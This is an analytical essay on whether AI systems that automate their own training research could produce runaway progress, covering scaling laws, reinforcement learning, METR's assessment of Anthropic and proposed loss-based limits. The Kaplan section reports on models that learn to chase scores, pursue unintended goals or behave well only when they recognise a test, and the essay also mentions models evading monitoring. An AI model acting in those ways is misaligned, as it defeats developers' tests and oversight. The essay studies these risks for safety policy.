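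A larger version took about 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. After 40 days it beat Master by 89 games to 11, a lead of about 360 points on the Elo scale used to rate players. By then it was improving much more slowly, but it was far stronger than any human player. AlphaZero used the method to learn chess, shogi and Go. In chess, it overtook the leading program Stockfish after about four hours of training and improved only slightly over the remaining five.

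The flattening therefore did not occur at the human level, where a method based on imitating humans might have stalled. Part of the flattening may come from the games themselves, since no player can do better than perfect play, and chess players draw more often as they get stronger.

Several features of board games made this possible. A computer can simulate a game exactly with very little computation, and the rules determine who won. A program playing itself always has an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games and the training signal never disappears. The number of legal moves is small enough for the program to search ahead. Searching finds better moves than the network's first guesses, and the network can learn from them.

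Learning from scratch by reinforcement is harder in language than in board games. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that an untrained model would have so many possible actions that it would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would produce a given five-token answer once in 10²⁵ attempts, whereas a beginner at Go wins half the time against another beginner. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked exactly, as results in board games can, but there is no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level, so developers have to find or generate harder problems as the model improves.

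### Creating ability or drawing it out

If language models need pretraining to get started, they might also be unable to go beyond it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argues this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the second. Its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, has risen from 10.5 to 45 per cent. But given 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues found that the range of solvable problems often narrowed in this way as training went on, and that the base models could already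 produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, could add new patterns of reasoning.

On this account, reinforcement learning turns rare successes into reliable ones. That is still valuable because few users will make 1,000 attempts and search for the right one. But the gains would stop once the base model's rare successes had all become common, and further gains would require better pretraining or a better teacher.

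*Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. One reason is that a model can guess the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison between base and trained models.

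Their experiments had mixed results. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024 on mathematical tests. On a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding some coding problems to the training reversed the effect on a programming test.

The team also sorted solutions by their basic strategy. Over 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.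 Cheng and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves just by making existing strategies more common.

Shen and colleagues could examine the effect of reinforcement learning more closely because they used chess puzzles, where every move has a known right answer. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened right moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a right move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened many wrong moves. Tang and colleagues describe an early phase in which the range of problems their trillion-parameter model could solve grew, and a longer phase in which the model became more reliable within that range.

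The distinction matters less on long tasks, where success rates multiply from step to step. A base model that takes the right action 10 per cent of the time at each of ten steps completes the task once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the task about a third of the time. The base model could already take every action required, but its successes on the whole task would have been too rare to observe in practice.

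*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, for models that use tools over several rounds, the trained model's lead over the base model grew as both were given more attempts, the opposite of the usual finding in mathematics. The training still worked by favouring some of the base model's existing strategies. The models improved mainly in how they used the information they retrieved rather than in what they searched for.

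### How far a stall in pretraining would bind

Even if reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, the base model affects how many and how soon. Shen and colleagues measured this by pretraining models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games. They varied the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning in 36 combinations and found that

R = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

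fitted the results. Here R is the share of puzzles solved and L is the pretraining loss. C is the compute for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference level. The value f(L) rises as the loss falls. The slope g is larger for models pretrained on more games and, to a lesser degree, for larger models.

Models with lower pretraining loss still solved more puzzles after more reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and the share of puzzles solved was −0.93 at the lowest reference level and −0.99 at the highest. The team found the same pattern on mathematical problems with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they saved at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

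Under this formula, a stall in pretraining would hold f(L) and g constant. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would still add the same amount until the S-curve began to flatten, but developers would no longer gain from better base models. They would probably move compute to reinforcement learning in response. In the best allocations for the 20-million-parameter chess model, reinforcement learning's share of total compute rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew.

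Frontier developers may be less constrained than these experiments suggest. The chess models with lower loss had usually seen more games, so the loss may partly reflect knowledge of chess. The team also kept its training recipe fixed, whereas developers keep improving theirs. Ivanov estimates that about half of recent progress in open models came at a fixed loss, which shows how much such changes can add.

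Tang and colleagues' model improved while its base model stayed the same. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, it scored 59.3 per cent on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The team then collected its shortest correct solutions, cut out redundant steps, and trained the original base model on them, which raised the score to 63.8 per cent. A second stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 72.7 per cent. The size of the base model still mattered. After the first stage, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2 per cent on the easier AIME problems of 2026, while a 104-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 per cent.

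## Whether AI systems that improve training could outrun diminishing returns

Tang and colleagues' model got better at mathematics because people found a better way to train it. AI systems now do part of the research on training methods, which could create a feedback loop. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, says that a smaller loss means a better model, clever ideas make the loss smaller, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. Each idea that improves training raises effective compute, so the developer can train the next model to a lower loss without more chips.

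AI systems might also be able to build smarter successors without any fall in pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then most likely build smarter ones, even if developers had agreed to a limit on pretraining loss.

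AI systems that improve training would face two kinds of diminishing returns. Each further reduction in loss takes more effective compute than the last, and improving training efficiency takes more research as the easy ideas run out. For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems would have to add research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### Why the loss itself cannot run away

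Under the refit, multiplying effective compute by ten removes about a third of the reducible loss, and multiplying it by a thousand removes about 70 per cent. From the predicted total loss of 1.880 at 10²⁶ FLOP, the loss could fall quickly for a while, but by no more than 0.063, because the floor is 1.817. Even a millionfold gain in effective compute would lower it only to 1.823.

Research output has no comparable known limit. If better methods let the same chips do a thousand times as much useful work, a developer could run far more AI researchers on them, or more capable ones. Runaway growth would therefore have to occur in the amount of research AI systems do or in the abilities of the finished systems.

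### Returns above and below one

The usual model of the loop relates the efficiency of AI software to all the research that has gone into it so far:

efficiency ∝ (total research effort)^r

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Suppose AI systems do all the research using a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research they do per month.

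If r is 2, efficiency doubles each time total research effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. Each doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before, but the AI systems doing it work twice as fast, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much new research as the one before, so it takes 1.19 times as long even though the systems work twice as fast. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

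The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months | 1.5 months |
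| Tenth doubling | 29 months | 6 months | 2.1 months | 8 days |
| All ten | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after a finite time (55 months if r is 1.2). Growth would have to slow before then, because the best methods must have some limit, and r would probably fall as researchers approached it.

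The r = 2 column also shows that the loss would fall only slightly during runaway growth in the AI systems' research capacity. The first ten doublings lower the total loss by about 0.045. The next ten would take less than three weeks and lower it by only another 0.013, even though research capacity would again grow a thousandfold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that twice the efficiency means twice the research. If doubling efficiency multiplies research output by 2^q, growth speeds up only if r × q is greater than 1. There is good reason to think q could be below 1. When a better method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, the best model for that loss has about 30 per cent fewer parameters under the refit. It therefore takes about 30 per cent less compute to run, so the same chips can run only 1.4 times as many copies. With q at about one half, r would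 have to exceed 2 for growth to speed up, unless developers also found ways to run models with less compute or used the gain to make each AI researcher more capable.

### What researchers have estimated

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research, r, in several fields. For the chess program Stockfish, r was about 0.8. Estimates for some other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1 but had wide margins of error. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That range extends well to either side of 1, so it does not settle whether the loop would speed up.

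Past data cannot easily settle this, because the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments grew together. Suppose efficiency doubled ten times while total human research effort doubled eight times. Counting only the people gives an r of 1.25. But if experimental compute doubled 16 times and mattered as much as people, the combined effort doubled 12 times and r is 0.83.

### The need for experiments

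Erdil and Besiroglu have objected that AI research needs compute as well as ideas. An AI system can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but a developer still has to train models to find out which work. If experiments take half of a project's time and thinking takes the other half, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed.

In a less strict version of the objection, extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of AI labour times the square root of experimental compute. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour multiplies output by only 1.41, so q is one half. If r is 1.2, which led to a runaway in the table, each doubling of efficiency now takes 26 per cent longer than the one before, instead of 11 per cent less time.

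Davidson replies that AI researchers could use the chips better by running smaller experiments, designing them more carefully and abandoning unpromising ones sooner. Gains in efficiency also reduce the compute needed to train a test model to a given level of ability. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many such experiments, which removes the bottleneck from the formula.

The reply depends on small experiments being informative about large models. Gundlach and colleagues' results count against this, because most of the gain they could explain came from the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. A developer who tested it only on tiny models would have underrated it. If useful experiments must be almost as large as the biggest training runs, and those runs keep growing, better methods don't let developers run more experiments.

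But the largest useful experiments may not need to grow. Anthropic's disclosure about the compute behind its 2026 models suggests that a developer can advance the frontier with training runs of less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier runs stay at that size while developers buy more chips, they can run more full-sized experiments each year. The stock of chips isn't fixed in practice, so some growth in research capacity would come from added hardware, not only from AI systems that improve training.

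### A direct test on training speed

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a small public version of research on improving training, volunteers compete to train a language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

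In 2026, METR used the project to compare the cost of research by people and by AI agents. It calculated that a 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. The calculation drew on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs to improve on an already highly optimised record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that human and AI research would be equally productive at a budget between zero and $3,300, depending on the model, with AI cheaper below that budget and people cheaper above it.

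The better models could already make real improvements to training, but on a larger budget people were still the better investment. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were unoriginal. The test used older models, so it understates what AI could contribute by late 2026. But frontier research may resemble this task less than the test suggests, because a two-minute run means that experiments take unusually little time and compute.

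### Estimates from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for a serious acceleration is its AI speeding up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later reviewed the company's internal data and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration then under way.

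METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast includes every cause. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that share very uncertain. Eighty per cent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but below it. The margin is too small to be reassuring, because if the true acceleration were threefold, the top of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of 2.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about her own reading of the report, thinks the threshold has been crossed, according to thezvi.

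METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but could not explain why it has lasted. This is plausible, but a series of ordinary breakthroughs could also last a year. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR ruled that out. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

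Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the whole company.

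There are other reasons to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that later models do speed developers up, but people may still misjudge the size of the effect. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, so unreliable answers can lead to underestimates of AI's effect as well as overestimates.

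If the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be evidence for a severe bottleneck, because twelve times the labour would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Labour would then have an exponent of only about 0.2 in a formula like the one for experiments, and r would have to be nearly 5 for the loop to speed up on a fixed stock of chips. The staff more likely overestimated their productivity, but there could be a bottleneck as well.

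Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, though Kwa, a METR researcher, is giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. If coding is half of a researcher's work, and output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else, then eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output if the rest of the work is unchanged.

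The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that researchers would not produce so much of it unless it was useful to them. If researchers had to do coding and other work in fixed proportion, each taking half the time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that they now rely more on code and less on other work, for instance by testing an idea instead of thinking it through. But as a reader of Kwa objected, a team can test more ideas without finding good ones more often. The code count shows that Anthropic's way of working has changed a great deal, though it is much weaker evidence of how quickly Anthropic discovers better training methods.

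### From assistance to automation

METR's interviewees said that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. This limits the strength of the feedback loop. If each doubling of efficiency makes people's research only 10 per cent more productive, q is about 0.14, and r would have to exceed 7 for progress to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues similarly concluded in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's finding two months later, because AI can double the pace of research once without causing a second doubling.

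The loop could strengthen abruptly as AI takes over the remaining tasks. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly, people do the rest at their old pace, and every part is necessary. Automating 26 per cent of the work then makes research only 1.35 times as fast, but automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast and 99 per cent a hundred times as fast, until experiments become the bottleneck. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which may also be the hardest.

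Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that critics cite the figure as a sign that the company is racing ahead. But Claude leads this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Claude may also take over the routine tasks first, in which case its share would rise quickly and then stall. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that Claude's share will not stall.

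### OpenAI's attribution and its forecast for 2027

OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in its loss in 2026 to long-term investment in research and compute, and only part of it to automation. Free Press Journal reports that AI had meaningful input into the design of OpenAI's latest models, but the company has not said which design choices this affected or how much of the gain it produced. If OpenAI's attribution is right, most of the bend in its loss curve is not evidence of a feedback loop.

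Pachocki nevertheless thinks that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin as soon as 2027. Mathematical results came in a sudden run at a loss of about 0.76, and he argues that deep learning research could change as suddenly because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. An AI system that could work through many such ideas might find many improvements that people had missed.

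The comparison is weakened by the fact that training methods are harder to test than proofs. A mathematician or a formal proof program can check a proof with little computing power, but testing a new training method requires training runs, some of them large. The forecast is more convincing for simple ideas that already help small models, because AI researchers could test thousands of them in small training runs. Even then, a stock of overlooked ideas could produce one burst of progress and then run out. Runaway progress would require the improved models to keep finding new ideas faster than the old ones ran out.

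### The case that nothing unusual has happened

Some observers see no acceleration in AI progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Claude Mythos in May 2026, Marcus cited a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam in which the model was not far above the existing trend on the ECI. Marcus also suspected that much of the recent progress came from tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. In September, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*

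METR's data from Anthropic weaken this case, because they include three unreleased models that were better than anything the public had seen, but they do not refute Naam entirely. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling would be a return to a normal pace. But METR says it could also have underestimated the acceleration, in part because automating more research tasks may speed up progress further.

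Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. After METR's report, many people moved their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, lower than the AI Futures Project does, but would be surprised, though not shocked, if it had still not arrived by the end of 2028. thezvi warns that small differences in the assumed rate of acceleration can move such dates a long way. Small differences in r can do the same. In the table, ten doublings of efficiency take about three years if r is 1.2 and more than twelve if it is 0.8, and the published estimates cannot yet distinguish between these values.

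## Whether a plateau in loss would be evidence against runaway gains

Since the published estimates of r can't settle whether AI progress will run away, both sides look for evidence in the loss curve. A plateau there seems an obvious reason for doubt, because AI systems can't keep building better successors if training stops making models better. The argument has four steps:

1. Models become more capable because their pretraining loss falls.
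2. Each further fall in loss takes several times as much of the inputs, such as chips and text.
3. Developers can't keep multiplying these inputs.
4. Gains in capability will therefore fade.

The best-known sceptics each hold only part of this argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for steps 2 and 3 in 2024. They thought developers were already using all the readily available text, and calculated that even transcribing all of YouTube would yield fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for Llama 3. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to human-level AI. But they reject step 1 because a scaling law describes only how well a model predicts text, and no known law governs which abilities appear as the loss falls.

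Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that compute has become a poor guide to performance, in part because small recent models often beat much larger, older ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has said for years that scaling laws are generalisations from past results and could stop holding at any time. He also doubts that larger language models will ever reason reliably.

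These positions are hard to combine, because if loss has little to do with ability, a plateau in loss is weak evidence of a plateau in ability. Sceptics who doubt step 1 need another reason to expect ability to stall.

### Inputs and other routes

Step 2 is correct for a fixed training method, but better methods can substitute for more chips, so only effective compute has to keep multiplying. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, and that he expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on them, even if training runs hardly grow.

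Step 3 holds for chips, money and human text. Efficiency must have a limit too, but nobody knows where it is. The argument also doesn't show when, or at what level, gains will fade. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no exponential trend lasts forever, but a trend that ended only after AI systems had overtaken human researchers would do little to ease worries about superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero's improvement also faded, but only after it had far surpassed the best human players.

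Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of trends that ended abruptly: processor clock speeds in the 2000s and aeroplane speeds in the 1970s. In both cases manufacturers decided that more speed wasn't worth the cost, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier trend. Flights take about as long now as they did in the 1970s, but computers kept getting faster after clock speeds levelled off. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip and designed specialised chips, including the graphics chips that now train AI models. A plateau in loss could resemble either case, depending on whether developers have other ways to raise capability.

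### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's models provide a test of step 1. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with nearly the same loss, yet the ECI score rose from 125.8 to 153.8. The next table also gives three scores in between. The first and last scores are from Epoch AI. The other three are from Anthropic's in-house version of the index, as reported by IT之家, so comparisons between the two sources are approximate.

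| Model | Release | Loss | Index score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 27 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | little different from GPT-4 | 153.8 | 7 |

If capability came only from lower loss, the score should hardly have changed, but it rose by 28 points. This refutes the simple form of step 1. Some of the rise may reflect the choice of tests, since *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. But only a very large distortion could explain the whole rise, and users also found the later models far more capable.

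A weaker version of step 1 may still be true, in which the base model determines how much ability post-training can draw out. The timing in the table fits this version quite well. For 14 months neither the loss nor the score changed much. Then OpenAI introduced reasoning training, and the score rose quickly at first and more slowly later, as if the new training were using up a fixed stock of ability. If the rate of gain had kept halving about every six months, OpenAI would have gained only three or four more points at that loss.

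Three intervals are too few to establish such a trend, and the rates depend on release dates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, for example, but did not release it until April 2025. The slowdown could also come from the method rather than the base model, in which case a new method might start another burst.

GPT-4.5's results suggest that lower loss still helps. Without reasoning training, it scored 137, ten points more than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. Better post-training in the nine months between the two releases may account for some of the difference. OpenAI has not published results for GPT-4.5's base model with the full reasoning training that o3 received, which would have shown how much further a better base model can improve performance.

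### Ord's distinction

Toby Ord separates three things that people tend to call "scaling": the scaling law itself, the yearly growth in the compute developers use to pretrain a frontier model, and the practical value of each tenfold increase in compute. He thinks the scaling law may well hold without even a kink, so his pessimism about progress doesn't depend on the law breaking down.

If the scaling law broke, loss would flatten severely with scale, and if compute stopped growing, loss could stall over time. But if the practical value of scaling fell, loss could keep falling as the law predicts while users noticed little difference between one model and the next. A falling loss therefore cannot refute Ord, and a stall over time is not by itself evidence about whether the law holds.

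### How much each plateau would tell us

An observation is evidence against runaway gains only if it is less likely when such gains are coming than when they are not. Suppose we start with a 50% probability of runaway gains within ten years. All the probabilities in the next table are invented. The last three rows cover every possible outcome for the industry's best loss over the next two years, so their probabilities add up to 1 in each column.

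| Observation | Probability if runaway gains are coming | Probability if they are not | Chance of runaway gains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss flattens within each run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Larger runs bring the shrinking gains that the law forecasts | 0.65 | 0.40 | 62% |
| Well-tuned runs at full compute fall short of the law | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
| The best loss stalls because developers invest elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.35 | 46% |

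We started from even odds, so the last column is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. For a break in the law, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or 17 per cent.

Flattening within a training run is not evidence against runaway gains, because it is equally likely whether or not they will happen. A break in the scaling law at full compute would be strong evidence against them, because it would mean that developers had tried to lower the loss with the best means available and failed. It would also close off one of the main routes by which AI systems could build better successors. A stall caused by a lack of investment leaves that route open, so it lowers the probability of runaway gains by only four percentage points. Developers could even have stopped investing because they found something better to spend their money on.

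The 0.05 is the figure most open to dispute. Someone who thinks post-training alone could sustain runaway gains might raise it to 0.15, and a break in the law would then lower the probability only to 38 per cent. An outsider who sees a stall without knowing its cause must combine the last two rows, which gives 0.35 against 0.60 and a probability of 37 per cent. Much of the disagreement over plateaus is therefore about what causes them.

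The evidence for a lack of investment before 2026 is good. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Tying up that many chips for months would have left too few for serving users and running experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5.

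Developers may also keep their best models unreleased. In late 2024, Bloomberg reported delays to Claude 3.5 Opus, and many readers took its absence as a sign that scaling had failed. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a different account from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which the model had scaled as expected, but Anthropic used it to generate training data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. SemiAnalysis published no loss figures to support its account, but the account shows how released models could stop improving while models in the laboratory continued to improve.

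GPT-4.5 comes closest to being a candidate for a real break. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes quoting the team that trained it, records OpenAI's convention that each whole number in a model's name stands for a hundredfold increase. Half a number should therefore mean about a tenfold increase. Under the refit, that increase should have lowered the loss much further than it did.

The same team said test loss scales predictably, which suggests that OpenAI's scaling law for its code may have a gentler slope than the refit. In that case, GPT-4.5's loss was on that curve, and people outside the company had expected too much. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the loss it forecast before the run.

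### The acceleration of 2026

The same test applies to evidence for runaway gains. Suppose the chance of a steep fall in loss in 2026 was 60 per cent if AI progress was starting to run away and 30 per cent if it was not. The fall would then raise the probability of runaway gains from 50 to 67 per cent. But if we learned that OpenAI's loss fell because the company had fixed old problems and resumed large runs, the two chances might be 35 and 30 per cent, and the probability would rise only to 54 per cent. Anyone who discounts the stall before 2026 because investment decisions caused it has to discount the later fall for the same reason.

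Progress can also accelerate without AI systems speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of its index nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year. AI systems could do little useful research then, so the rise of reasoning models is a more likely cause.

Claude Mythos Preview, one of the biggest jumps of 2026, may be another example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. The company had interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that it could not back this up publicly without revealing the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspected that larger or better pretraining had contributed.

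More recent evidence comes from 机器之心, which describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. This is good evidence against a plateau at Anthropic, but a loss curve cannot show whether people or AI systems had the ideas behind the improvement.

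METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. The public can't see most of the evidence, and the assessment says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment should therefore raise outsiders' expectations of runaway gains more than OpenAI's loss curve does, but less than METR's headline figure might suggest.

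### Pachocki's limits

Developers could also create a plateau on purpose. In the post that revealed OpenAI's losses, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to Free Press Journal, he wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and states what developers must achieve before passing it, followed by a framework for later limits.

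One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki expects AI to help with such work, but not fast enough to keep up with a surge in pretraining.

He favours loss because he thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better compression. Mint quotes him as saying that a measure based on loss would also work no matter how much of the research AI systems do. A limit on compute per training run lacks this advantage, since a better method can produce a stronger model with less compute. McCandlish warns that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. A limit on loss covers every improvement in pretraining, whether it comes from chips, text or ideas.

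The proposal is still only an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, Reuters found that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

If developers adopted such a limit, the resulting plateau would not be evidence against runaway gains, because the curve would flatten whether or not such gains were possible. Developers would also stop making the large runs that could reveal a break in the scaling law. Anthropic's decision to move its next pretraining run from November to January raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule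 or will see the run begin. If Anthropic's loss is flat in early 2027, outsiders will have to rely on the company's explanation.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which IT之家 describes most fully. The first is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. For instance, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

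The second drawback is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. The third is that developers who could not improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers did not intend.

Kaplan's evidence for the third point is that Anthropic's larger pretrained models have scored lower for misaligned behaviour in automated tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The differences are modest, and Kaplan cautions that the models have also become better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would get a low score without being safer.

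Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead of setting a single limit on loss. Developers would test finished models on benchmarks such as the ECI, measure directly how well models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also bring in outside auditors and wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Anthropic has started to use such a wait on a small scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it exempts work on safety and security.

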